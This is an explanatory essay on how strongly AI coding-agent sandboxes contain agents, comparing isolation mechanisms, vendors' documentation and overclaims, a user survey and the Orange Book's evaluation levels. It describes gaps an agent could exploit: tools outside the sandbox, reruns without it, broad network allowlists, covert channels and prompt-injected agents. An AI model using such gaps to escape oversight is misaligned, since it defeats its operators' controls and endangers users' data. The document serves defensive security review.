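# Stating how strongly an AI agent's sandbox contains it

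## What a containment claim says

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop until a task is done. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as running an operating-system command, editing a file or sending a request to another service, and the program carries it out and returns the result. Models make mistakes, and attackers can redirect them by planting instructions in text they read (prompt injection), so developers usually limit what an agent's commands can access or change. An environment that imposes these limits is called a sandbox, and a statement that the limits hold is called a containment claim.

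The word "sandbox" indicates very little about how strong the containment is, because it can refer to a settings file on a laptop or to a separate machine. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo point out in *AI Sandboxes* (2026) that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials, and that the common name gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence these environments produce.

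### One command, from the model to the host

The agent runtime is the software and machines in which an agent runs its commands, code and tools. Engineers often call its central program the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model only produces text. When that text requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again.

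Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug, and the model, running on its provider's servers, returns a request to run the project's tests. The model's instructions could already include a limit. Codex, for example, describes the sandbox in the prompt, including which folders are writable. This description informs the model but doesn't enforce the limits. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, so later text can override it.

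The request then reaches the harness, which can apply a rule, refuse, or ask the user. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, separates this step from isolation. Permissions control whether a tool call runs, and isolation restricts what the command can access while it runs. The difference matters for a test suite, because a user who approves one short command may be approving dozens of programs that it will start.

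If the harness goes ahead, the operating system starts the command. This is the first point at which a limit can hold regardless of what the model intends. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the system can start the process with reduced rights, which every process it launches inherits. Each attempt to open a file or a network connection is then a system call, a request that a kernel (the core of an operating system) can refuse. Beneath the kernel there may be a hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, and beneath that is the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs.

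Tests often download packages, so some traffic leaves the machine. A network filter or proxy can restrict this traffic to approved addresses, and a proxy can also hold passwords and keys so they never enter the sandbox. Finally, the harness sends the test output to the model, and no sandbox closes that path. Anthropic notes that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without isolation.

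### Classes of isolation

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies, and the main division is between programs that use the host's kernel and programs that have a kernel of their own. (Prasakis also lists isolation inside a programming language's runtime, which suits a single program better than an agent that needs a whole command line.)

Operating-system policy is the lightest class. The command runs on the host as an ordinary process, and the host's kernel blocks whatever the policy forbids. Developers usually use Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap or Landlock on Linux. The command shares the kernel and hardware with everything else on the machine, and often most of the files too. According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere on the computer but write only in the developer's working folder.

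A container is a group of processes with its own view of the filesystem, the process list and the network, but it shares the host's kernel. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends something stronger than a standard container for agents that run code they have generated, because one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. In the strict sense, an escape means defeating the boundary, which is a different kind of failure from using a path that somebody left open.

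A userspace kernel is a program that sits between the container and the host's kernel. The best known is Google's gVisor. Its main component, the Sentry, handles most system calls itself, while a separate process called the Gofer handles files. Hostile code would have to compromise the Sentry first, and would then have only limited access to the host kernel. However, the sandbox still relies on the host kernel and shared hardware. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that sandboxes started from the same image may also share some storage, and that differences in timing can then leak information between them. The extra layer also slows programs down. According to Anthropic's guide to deploying agents, the slowdown is roughly zero for pure computation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 for work that opens and closes many files.

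A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which hardware virtualization separates from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud services, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. A flaw in the microVM's kernel does not directly compromise the host, but the microVM still shares the processor, the hypervisor, and the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. For this reason, Anthropic cautions in its guide that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor. Published flaws are a partial measure of the difference.

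A separate machine without a network shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with anything worth protecting. Its only remaining connection to other systems is whatever carries work in and results out, such as a disk and the person holding it. The drawback is that the agent's model must also run on that machine, which rules out any agent whose model runs only in a provider's data centre.

These classes are ordered by how much the sandboxed program shares, which is not a complete ranking of strength. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but finds Seatbelt harder to place, because it shares the kernel but also enforces a policy at the kernel level. Prasakis therefore asks for a threat model, which states who or what the boundary is meant to contain and what skill, time and tools they have.

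### Two older meanings of "contained"

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those people might be malicious and able to write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that the designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls contained little more than accidents and errors.

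Anderson's panel favoured a remedy called the reference monitor, in which the system checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what is authorized. The component that does the checking must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. It must also always be invoked. Any programs that may skip the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

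Anderson applied the test to a real machine, the Honeywell 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system, GCOS III, performed input and output on the program's behalf, and the hardware check was off for most of that work, so it was not always invoked. Counting GCOS III as part of the checking mechanism would bring the mechanism to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into GCOS III.

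Agent sandboxes fail in similar ways. OpenAI's first prototype for Windows limited network access through settings that common tools obey, but any program that ignored the settings could still connect. Wiesen calls that limit "advisory". OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules tied to a dedicated user account. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex's own sandbox applies only to its shell tool, and Bolin states that tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent further abilities) must enforce their own guardrails. Containers rely on the Linux kernel for isolation, and the kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, so they fall far short of Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to check. A stripped-down hypervisor is appealing largely because it moves the boundary into something people have a better chance of checking.

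A reference monitor controls what a program may reach. What the program then does with data it is allowed to read is a separate matter, and Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, took it up a year later. A customer runs a service that someone else wrote and gives it confidential data. How can the customer stop the service from passing the data to its owner? Lampson divided the possible leaks by the channel they use:

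- storage channels, such as a file that the service writes and another program can read
- legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, whose contents can encode information
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all, such as the service's effect on the load of the system

A covert channel may be slow and noisy, but Lampson observed that with suitable encoding, any nonzero effect on the system is enough to send data reliably.

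A program is guaranteed to be confined if it calls no other program. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it impractical, because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. A looser rule lets a confined program call others that are either trusted or confined themselves. The trusted programs must then block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could list all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. A customer willing to accept some leakage can settle for a cap on its rate. Confinement in this sense is partly a matter of quantity, and saying that a program "cannot leak" is a very strong claim.

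For most agents, permitted channels matter more than covert ones. A permitted channel is a path that the boundary leaves open on purpose, such as a package server, a shared folder or a credential. Anthropic warns that any approach that allows outbound network traffic can leak data the agent can read. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines "complete isolation" as separating parties into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible". An agent that sends its results to a user over a network does not meet that definition.

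Prasakis makes a similar distinction for present-day agents. A "south" boundary protects the host from the agent, which is close to Anderson's concern. A "north" boundary faces the outside world and keeps the data in the sandbox from leaving, which was Lampson's concern, but it also protects outsiders from the agent. A sandbox may be strong at one boundary and weak at the other.

### Mechanism, policy and assurance

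When developers call an agent "sandboxed", they usually combine three things without distinguishing them. The mechanism is the component that enforces limits, such as a kernel, a hypervisor or a network filter. The policy is the set of limits someone has configured it to enforce on which folders, addresses and credentials the agent can use. Assurance is the grounds for believing that both work as described.

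A sandbox with a strong mechanism can still leave the developer's files exposed. Docker offers a free product that runs each agent in a microVM. By default, the usual start command gives the agent write access to the current folder on the host, where its edits appear at once. That folder can hold build scripts and other files that the developer's own tools later run outside the microVM, with the developer's rights, so Docker advises users to review changes before running anything. The default list of allowed internet addresses also includes broad wildcards, some of which cover many services unrelated to AI. Neither exposure requires a flaw in the hypervisor. Docker also offers a stricter mode in which the agent sees the repository read-only and works on a private copy. This mode uses the same mechanism but keeps the developer's files much safer.

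A microVM with write access to the developer's entire home folder and unrestricted network access would contain very little, even if its hypervisor were flawless, because most of what the developer cares about is already inside. The hardened container in Anthropic's deployment guide has no network interface of its own, mounts the code read-only, and sends all outside traffic through a proxy. Its mechanism is weaker than the microVM's because it shares the host's kernel. Yet it would protect the developer far better against an agent that has been misled by planted text and has no kernel flaw to exploit. That advantage could disappear against an attacker who does have such a flaw.

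Policies are also easy to change. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex's standard mode for local work keeps the network off and that one configuration setting turns it on. A user could truthfully describe the agent as sandboxed in either case.

Assurance is the part of a containment claim that product descriptions most often omit. Anthropic's deployment guide rates the isolation strength of both gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent (with correct setup)". It explains the architecture behind each, but cites no test, audit or proof for the rating. The rating may well be right, but readers can't tell how confident to be in it. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic for publishing a fuller account. But good documentation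 mostly answers questions about mechanism and policy, and showing that a sandbox works as documented takes a different kind of evidence.

### What "isolated" leaves open

Consider the sentence "the agent runs in an isolated sandbox". A careful reader would want to ask:

- Isolated from what? The host's files, the internet, stored credentials and other customers' agents are separate things to protect.
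- Which of the agent's actions does the sandbox cover? Claude Code's built-in sandbox, like that of Codex, wraps shell commands and leaves out MCP servers.
- Against whom? A model that blunders, a model following planted instructions and a capable model searching for a way out are adversaries of very different strength. Anderson put this question first: designers should define the threats before they design anything.
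- In which configuration? Anthropic ships Claude Code's sandbox switched off. If a user turns it on and a required component is missing, the product by default runs commands without it.
- On what evidence? A design argument, a check of the settings and a serious attempt to break out support different conclusions.
- As of when? Until version 2.1.260 of Claude Code, its strict sandbox mode covered the shell commands that users typed themselves in every session. It now covers them only in some.

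Even a claim that names the product may not identify which sandbox it describes. Anthropic runs code from its claude.ai chat service in a gVisor container. For Claude Code, it uses operating-system policy to contain shell commands on a user's own computer and a virtual machine to contain cloud sessions.

Singh and colleagues propose a form for claims that would answer most of these questions. Whoever makes the claim names the sandbox, the assumptions, any interventions and the measurement procedure, then states which property the system showed in the tests that were run and how uncertain that result is. They can draw conclusions about real deployment only as far as the assumptions justify them.

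An overclaim is a containment claim that is stronger or broader than its evidence. The claim can exceed the evidence on any of the questions above. For example, a developer may have evidence only about shell commands but make a claim about "the agent", or may have tested only against accidents but make a claim that names no adversary. Singh and colleagues use "over-claiming" in nearly the same sense, to mean reading bounded evidence as a guarantee about deployment.

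In an older version of its *Sandboxing* page, Anthropic told users that even if an attacker manipulated Claude Code through prompt injection, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". Further down, it listed file tools that ran outside the sandbox and warned that allowing broad internet domains could let data out. The design supported a much narrower claim about which files and addresses shell commands could reach. Anthropic's blog post *Beyond permission prompts* went further and described a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated". Anthropic's more recent wording, that isolation "reduces the impact of a breach, but it does not eliminate risk", fits the design far better.

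The older sentence is an overclaim rather than a lie. A liar believes the statement is false, and a company trying to deceive its users would hardly print the limitations on the same page. An overclaim also differs from an honest mistake, which is an error of fact. Docker's security page, as of November 2026, seems to contain an honest mistake. In one passage Docker describes a folder of shared agent instructions as read-only by default, and in another as writable unless the user opts out. Someone probably updated one passage and missed the other. Correcting a sentence would fix that, whereas fixing an overclaim requires narrowing the statement or getting better evidence.

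A containment claim can be an overclaim even if it is true. Anderson held that when a "tiger team" tries to break into a computer system and fails, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends so heavily on who was on the team. A developer whose sandbox survives such an attack can report that these people, with this much time, did not get out, but claiming that escape is impossible would go beyond what the test showed.

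## What developers of agent tools say about their sandboxes

The table below compares five products' documentation on how strongly their sandboxes contain an agent. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that developers run on their own computers, and Cursor is a code editor with an agent built in. Docker Sandboxes runs only other companies' agents, in a microVM.

The Gemini CLI entries follow Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, and the Cursor entries follow Cursor's *Run Modes*. The Codex entries rely mainly on OpenAI's *Permissions* and *Sandbox*, and the Docker entries rely mainly on Docker's security page and its *Default security posture*. The entries cover only agents on the user's own machine, because several of these companies also sell cloud versions with different boundaries.

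| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Cursor | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Google, August 2026 | Cursor, November 2026 | Docker, November 2026 |
| Mechanism | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and a system-call filter on Linux; OpenAI's own design on Windows | User's choice, including Seatbelt, containers, gVisor and Windows file labels | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock or bubblewrap on Linux | MicroVM |
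| On by default? | No | Yes | No | Yes, for shell commands in the recommended mode | Yes, for any agent started through it |
| Outside the sandbox | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and computer use, approved exceptions | The main program, if the user sandboxes only individual tools | MCP and web-fetch calls, commands that need wider access | Local MCP servers |
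| Open by default | Reading most of the computer, writing to the working folder | Reading most of the computer, writing to the working folder | On macOS: broad reading, the whole network, writing to the project | Reading most of the computer, writing to the workspace, a long list of domains | Writing to the current folder, a list of domains |
| Adversary named | An agent compromised by prompt injection | Prompt injection, malicious projects | Accidents, untrusted code | None | An agent with full control inside the microVM |
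| Evidence offered | Open-source code, checks for the user to run | A command for trying out the sandbox | Commands for inspecting the sandbox | A variable showing which mechanism is active | A description of the layers, a command listing network rules |
| Limits admitted | Broad domains can leak data; incomplete isolation | Some network tricks remain possible; weaker fallback on Windows | Some risk remains | The model that reviews other calls makes mistakes | Edited project files can run on the host; default domains are broad |

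Developers give little evidence of how strong their sandboxes are, and most of it consists of ways for users to confirm that the sandbox is on. Anthropic, for example, suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home folder, which should fail. That failure confirms that the sandbox blocks one ordinary write, but it does not show how well the sandbox would withstand someone trying to defeat it. In the documentation compared here, no developer cites an outside test, an audit or a proof.

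As with Anthropic's products, readers may not be able to tell the class of isolation from the name alone. A Gemini CLI user who has "turned on the sandbox" may be relying on Seatbelt, an ordinary container or gVisor. The same is true of some hosted platforms, which run agents on the provider's machines. Prasakis lists E2B as using microVMs, but lists Daytona under both shared-kernel isolation and microVMs, so a reader told only that an agent "runs on Daytona" can't tell whether it has its own kernel.

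### Defaults

OpenAI applies Codex's sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Zed, a code editor with its own agent, does the same for the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools. Anthropic and Google leave their sandboxes off until the user enables them.

The companies also differ on what should happen when the sandbox doesn't work. In that case, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, but users can set it to exit instead. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy. Refusing supports a containment claim much better, because the developer sees the failure. A developer whose agent continues without the sandbox may believe that the limits still apply.

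Settings with the same name can have opposite effects in different products. Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty, meaning the user has approved no address in advance. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a coding agent with a setting of the same name, but an empty list there allows every address. A reviewer who knew one product could easily misread the other's configuration file.

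Some summaries make default settings sound stricter or looser than they are. Cursor describes network access for sandboxed commands as "Blocked by default, then opened by your network mode", but the default network mode opens it to nearly 100 domains. Most of them serve software packages or programming languages, but the list also includes github.com and google.com. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leave the sandbox. Cursor publishes the full list, but users have to read well past the summary to find it.

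Google lists limiting file access to the project directory as a benefit of sandboxing in Gemini CLI. However, the default profile on macOS limits writing to that directory but allows broad reading and unrestricted network access. A misled agent could therefore read a private file elsewhere on the computer and send it to a stranger without bypassing any of the sandbox's restrictions. Google also offers stricter profiles that restrict reading and route traffic through a proxy, but users have to select them.

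### What runs outside

Claude Code's file and web tools follow permission rules instead of the sandbox's limits. If a user blocks shell commands from reading a file, Claude's file-reading tool can still open it unless a permission rule also forbids that. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers have the user's full access. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the user's real desktop.

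Zed also states plainly that its sandbox does not cover the editor, extensions, language servers, ordinary terminal tabs or any external agents the user runs in Zed. A list like this is more useful to a reviewer than another paragraph on how the sandbox works, because it shows where to look for the remaining exposure.

A command that starts inside the sandbox can also end up running outside it. Some tools need more access than the sandbox gives them, so all four coding agents have a procedure for exceptions. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may run it again without the sandbox. The user normally must approve the second attempt, but in one mode a separate model decides instead. Cursor's recommended mode also uses a model, currently the small Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to judge both these repeat attempts and calls that never enter the sandbox. Cursor warns that this model can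 allow calls the user would have blocked. Codex users can also let a reviewer agent handle approvals.

The operating system no longer contains those commands, so containment depends on the judgement of a person or a model. A claim about the sandbox should therefore mention who or what can grant exceptions. Cursor gives no error rate for its reviewing model, so readers can't work out how often a harmful command would get through.

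In Claude Code, these exceptions are riskier in the mode that skips permission prompts, which a user might reasonably turn on because the sandbox is active. In that mode, Claude Code can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking, and sandboxed commands can connect to addresses the user never approved. Users can close both gaps with further settings. Anthropic also states that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs, and recommends adding a container or virtual machine around it.

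Docker runs the agent in a microVM, which is a stronger boundary than Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Zed uses locally, but its usual mode lets the agent edit Git hooks on the host. Hooks are small programs that Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can run when a developer performs certain actions. An agent that could write a hook could have its own code run later with the developer's full access. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor protect existing hooks from sandboxed commands by default, and Zed doesn't let its agent even request write access to the folder that holds them. Docker warns users to check hooks separately, because Git's ordinary list of changes does not include them.

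Docker keeps passwords and keys on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. If the user is running an SSH agent (a program that signs login requests with the user's private keys), Docker also connects the sandbox to it. Processes in the sandbox can then request signatures, though they can't read the keys. The claim that a key never enters the microVM is true, and keeping the key out protects against its theft, but a misled agent can still use it while the sandbox is running.

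### Four kinds of statement

Developers make four kinds of statement about containment, and each needs different support.

Statements of mechanism identify a component and the limit it enforces. Anthropic states that on Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network namespace with no connection to the user's network. Anyone with the product can check this by reading the code or trying to connect. OpenAI's statement that Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS is another statement of mechanism. These statements are usually the most reliable part of the documentation, but they don't establish how well the component resists attack.

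Other sentences describe what a sandbox is meant to achieve. Google lists "Prevent accidental system damage or data loss" as a benefit, and OpenAI writes that Codex "helps protect your code and data". These statements of intention are almost impossible to disprove because they don't specify a level of protection. They mislead readers who take them for descriptions of the mechanism, which is an easy mistake to make with Google's line about the project directory.

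A guarantee promises an outcome without exceptions. In *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic wrote that filesystem isolation "ensures that Claude can only access or modify specific directories". But according to its current documentation, sandboxed commands can by default read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, and Claude's file tools run outside the sandbox. Google promises "complete process isolation" for Gemini CLI's containers, although processes in a container still share the host's kernel. To support a guarantee, a developer needs evidence about every route across the sandbox's boundary, which a description of one mechanism doesn't provide.

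Some developers rank one product or method above another. Google, for example, calls gVisor the "Strongest isolation available". This is plausible among the five methods that Gemini CLI supports, because the other four let the sandboxed program use the host's kernel directly. To support the claim for sandboxes in general, Google would need to argue that gVisor is stronger than a microVM, and it doesn't.

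Docker's sales page, *Sandboxes*, claims that all its competitors make customers choose between real isolation in someone else's cloud and "weaker walls" on their own machine. But Prasakis found several other products that run agents in microVMs on the user's own computer, including Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM. Docker also makes a narrower claim, that only its product runs the same microVM design locally and in the cloud and can move a sandbox between them. That may still be true, but it is a claim about convenience, and a customer could mistake it for one about how strongly the sandbox contains an agent.

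Developers' disagreements about a mechanism can be more informative than their comparisons. Windows gives files and processes an integrity level, and a process with a low level normally can't change files with a higher one. Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox lowers the level of the files the agent has to write, and Google notes that the change remains after the session ends. OpenAI considered the same approach for Codex and rejected it because any other low-integrity process on the computer could then write to the developer's project. OpenAI had an interest in defending its design, but it gave a specific reason that other engineers can assess.

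### A careful statement and an overclaim

OpenAI is careful in describing the limits of a Codex network check that guards against DNS rebinding. In this attack, someone who controls a domain name changes the address behind it so that an approved name leads to a private machine. Codex looks up each name before allowing a connection and blocks names that lead to private addresses. OpenAI calls this a best-effort check that reduces the risk without eliminating it, and explains that full prevention would require keeping the same address for the whole connection. It tells users who expect hostile domain names to add a control at a lower level.

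In that passage, OpenAI explains what the check does, which attack it addresses, why some risk remains and who should not rely on it. OpenAI gives no test results to show that the check works as designed, but it claims no more than the design can support.

Docker says on its sales page that a microVM puts a hardware boundary between the agent and the user's machine, with "no path back to the host". It also promises that the host "stays untouched" and says it is safe to let an agent run without permission prompts.

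Docker's own security page contradicts the claim that the host stays untouched. It lists what crosses back to the host, including changes to the workspace and outgoing connections through a proxy. It also warns that local MCP servers run on the host with the host's permissions. In the usual mode, the agent edits the user's real files.

Docker could reply that "path" means only a way through the hypervisor, and that a sales page has to be short. That reading makes the sentence more defensible, but the sentence would then mean that Docker's virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM, has no exploitable flaw. Docker wrote that program, and the sales page cites no test or audit of it. The product is also new. Docker released its command-line tool in January 2026, according to Prasakis.

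Docker could make a supportable claim that is hardly any longer. It could say that each agent runs in a microVM with its own kernel, that by default the agent can change files in the current folder and connect to approved addresses, and that local MCP servers run outside the microVM. This would drop the promise of safety, which Docker has not supported, but keep what makes the product attractive.

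Prasakis makes more restrained claims about SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for macOS. In the threat model, the agent is an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Prasakis says that the case for SideKernel's security is based on its architecture and that nobody has formally reviewed the implementation. Few of the companies are as direct with their customers about what kind of evidence is missing.

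### What is promised and what is running

Documentation is good evidence of what a company promised on a certain date, and a customer can hold the company to that promise. It is much weaker evidence of how well the sandbox contains an agent on a particular computer, because the user may have changed the settings or installed an older version, and the software may not work as its developer describes.

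Anthropic's version notes show that the strength of Claude Code's sandbox depends on the version. Claude Code has a strict mode that stops Claude from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could turn strict mode off even if the user had turned it on, and this included projects downloaded from someone else. Before version 2.1.284, the sandbox's proxy connected to any address an approved domain name pointed to, including addresses on the user's own machine. The current documentation is accurate for the current version, but older versions have a weaker sandbox than it describes.

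Anthropic records these changes, and readers need such notes to match an old claim to the version of the product it described. Cursor keeps a similar changelog, which shows that users could not restrict the agent's reading to the workspace until version 3.23, released on October 1, 2026.

Some products also let users check which protections are active. On Linux, Cursor sets a variable in every sandboxed process that shows whether Landlock or the fallback is active. Docker has a command that lists the network rules in force. An organisation that wants to claim its agents are sandboxed could record this output from its own machines, along with the product's version and settings. That would be better evidence than a link to the product's website, although it could not reveal a flaw in the sandbox boundary.

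### How many developers use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed potential users before building SideKernel. Of the 80 people who responded, 68 used coding agents. Among those 68:

- 26 (38%) currently ran their agents in an isolation environment
- 7 (10%) had done so and stopped
- 35 (51%) had never done so

Docker Sandboxes was the most common choice among the 26 current users (12), followed by full virtual machines (9). Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one and 11 knew of no good option. Six of the seven who had stopped using one said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

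Current and former users complained most about getting network connections to work, setting up their tools again and sharing files with the host. These problems come largely from the restrictions that make a sandbox useful, so developers who want more customers have a reason to loosen those restrictions. Prasakis loosened them openly in SideKernel, which shares the current folder and automatically makes the sandbox's network ports available on the host. The paper describes the risks of both choices, including the risk that a malicious agent could destroy anything in the folder.

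The 38% figure comes from a small sample that may not be representative. Prasakis recruited people through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and student forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of the coding-agent users worked in cybersecurity. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Prasakis treats the results as an informal signal and expects real use to be significantly lower, because the respondents were unusually aware of security.

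That expectation is reasonable for sandboxes that people install separately, but the survey seems to have missed many built-in ones. Seven of the people who said they had "never" used a sandbox explained that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. Counting them as users would raise the share of sandbox users to 49%. Of all 68 people, 26 used Codex, whose sandbox is on by default, and some of them may have been using that sandbox without thinking of it as an isolation environment. Those 26 may include some of the seven and some people already counted as sandbox users.

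By contrast, Anthropic's description of what Claude Code's sandbox blocks applies only to people who have turned the sandbox on. Fifty-nine of the 68 used Claude Code, but the survey gives no figure for how many of them had done so.

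## Government evaluation levels, from the Orange Book to Common Criteria

None of the five developers compared above cites an outside evaluation of its sandbox. Governments have offered such evaluations for other security products since the 1980s. A developer submits a product, outside evaluators examine it against published requirements, and the product receives a level. Buyers can then compare products without studying each design, if they know what the level means.

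### The Orange Book

The US government published the first widely used set of levels in August 1983. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), is better known as the Orange Book. The department wanted to measure how far it could trust a computer with classified data, and to be able to use the same measure in purchase contracts. Anderson contributed to the Orange Book, and his reference monitor is its central idea.

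The Orange Book's requirements cover security features, such as audit logs, and assurance that those features work. The requirements for both increase across seven classes, grouped into divisions D, C, B and A.

| Class | Features added | Assurance added |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | None: the system failed its evaluation for a higher class |
| C1 | Logins; owners decide who may use their files | Tests show no obvious way around the controls |
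| C2 | Individual accountability, audit logs, no leftover data in reused storage | A search for obvious flaws in isolation and in the protection of audit data |
| B1 | Sensitivity labels, and access rules that users cannot override | A stated policy model; experts analyse the design and code, and the developer fixes the flaws they find |
| B2 | The same rules for every user, program and resource; stronger authentication | A formal policy model, covert-channel analysis, strict control of changes |
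| B3 | Alarms for suspicious events, recovery procedures | An enforcement mechanism small enough to analyse and test, as Anderson had asked |
| A1 | None | Formal specification and verification of the design, secure distribution |

A1 requires the same features as B3, but with stronger evidence that the system provides them. A1 verification covers the system's design but not its program code. Machine-checked proofs of code came later.

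The Department of Defense assigned systems whose trustworthiness rests mainly on test results to the lower classes. It reasoned that no test procedure for something as complex as a computer can be exhaustive, so a later attack may always succeed. Anderson had drawn much the same lesson from tiger teams.

The department also set minimums for testing. For division C, a team of at least two people had to devise at least five attempts to bypass the system's protections and spend at least 20 hours at the machine. For division A, the minimum was three people, 25 attempts and 50 hours per person, over three to six months. A buyer can judge from these figures how hard the evaluators tried, although 50 hours is only about six working days.

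Windows reached class C2, which has discretionary access controls. The owner of a file can decide who may use it, and so can any program running on the owner's behalf. A coding agent that runs as its user could therefore give others access to that user's files even if every C2 control worked as designed. Only classes B1 and above require the system to impose rules that users and their programs cannot change.

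From B2 upwards, developers also had to deal with covert channels. Lampson had considered a cap on the rate of leakage, and the department put numbers on it:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth is high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought it inappropriate to call a system "secure" if it could leak as fast as a terminal could print.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
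- Where possible, administrators should be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

The limits protect long documents better than short secrets. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes.

A class described a product independently of any particular use, and it did not by itself permit anyone to process classified data. An official still had to approve each installation after considering its users, data and physical security. For an AI agent, the equivalent step would be to check which folders, credentials and network addresses a particular user has opened to it.

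### Windows NT and the missing network

In mid-1995, Windows NT 3.5 with Service Pack 3 received a C2 rating. Lee and Schell (1996), in *Network Security*, quote the government's list of evaluated products, according to which the evaluated configuration "does not include a network environment" and both the workstation and server editions are treated as standalone machines. They conclude that installing a network card took a computer out of its evaluated configuration.

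Lee and Schell were writing for Novell, whose network software competed with Windows NT, but on this point they were quoting a government document. The Orange Book's acknowledgements also list Schell as one of its original architects and a former deputy director of the centre that ran the evaluations.

Microsoft promoted the rating in its *C2 Security Overview*, a page headed "Network Operating System". The page opens with the importance of protecting information on networks and ends by stating that Microsoft designed security features "into every facet of the operating system". In between, Microsoft discloses that the evaluators had finished only with the standalone system, which it calls the "node", and that the networking evaluation was still in process. Lee and Schell disputed that a network evaluation was in process, because by May 1996 the government had posted no letter of agreement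 for one.

The full page explains the limits of the rating, but a reader who saw only the heading and the conclusion would probably believe that evaluators had approved a secure network server, which they had not examined. Similarly, someone who reads Docker's sales page today but not its security page could miss the limits of its containment.

The C2 rating also did not mean that NT was hard to attack. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (September 1995) reported warnings from security experts that unauthorized people with basic programming skills could easily penetrate it. Those warnings could be true even if the evaluation was correct, because C2 requires a search only for obvious flaws.

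Later versions of the product were also credited with the rating. Ed Curry, whose company had worked for Microsoft on the NT evaluation, said that government customers were buying NT 3.51 and 4.0 in the false belief that these versions were certified, and that Microsoft encouraged the mistake (GCN, 1998). Microsoft's spokesman, Keith Hodson, replied that the company had stated its position "very clearly" and had not duped anyone. But according to Route Fifty's *Former Microsoft contractor Ed Curry says that the company deliberately misled government buyers* (1998), he acknowledged that one passage was badly worded, because it mentioned NT 4.0 and then claimed a certification that belonged to 3.5. Microsoft removed the statement.

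Curry considered the wording deliberate. The reported facts don't settle that, and they don't need to for a buyer's purposes, because the passage could mislead either way. (What the law requires to show deception is a separate matter.)

NT 4.0 earned its own C2 rating in December 1999. This time the evaluation covered six configurations, including servers and workstations on a network. Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* lists them and warns administrators that running an evaluated configuration is different from having a certified system.

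The press release made a much less careful claim. The government had also validated the cryptographic services in Windows 95, 98, NT 4.0 and 2000 under a separate standard, FIPS 140-1. Microsoft (1999) combined the two results and told customers that they now had "formal, third-party verification of the security" of all four systems. This overstated the coverage, because for three of the four, the evaluators had checked only the cryptography.

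### Common Criteria

During the 1990s, governments in North America and Europe replaced their separate schemes with a joint one called Common Criteria. It uses a security target, a document written by the developer, instead of the Orange Book's fixed bundles of features. The security target specifies the exact product and configuration, the threats the product should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it provides. Evaluators then check the product against that document.

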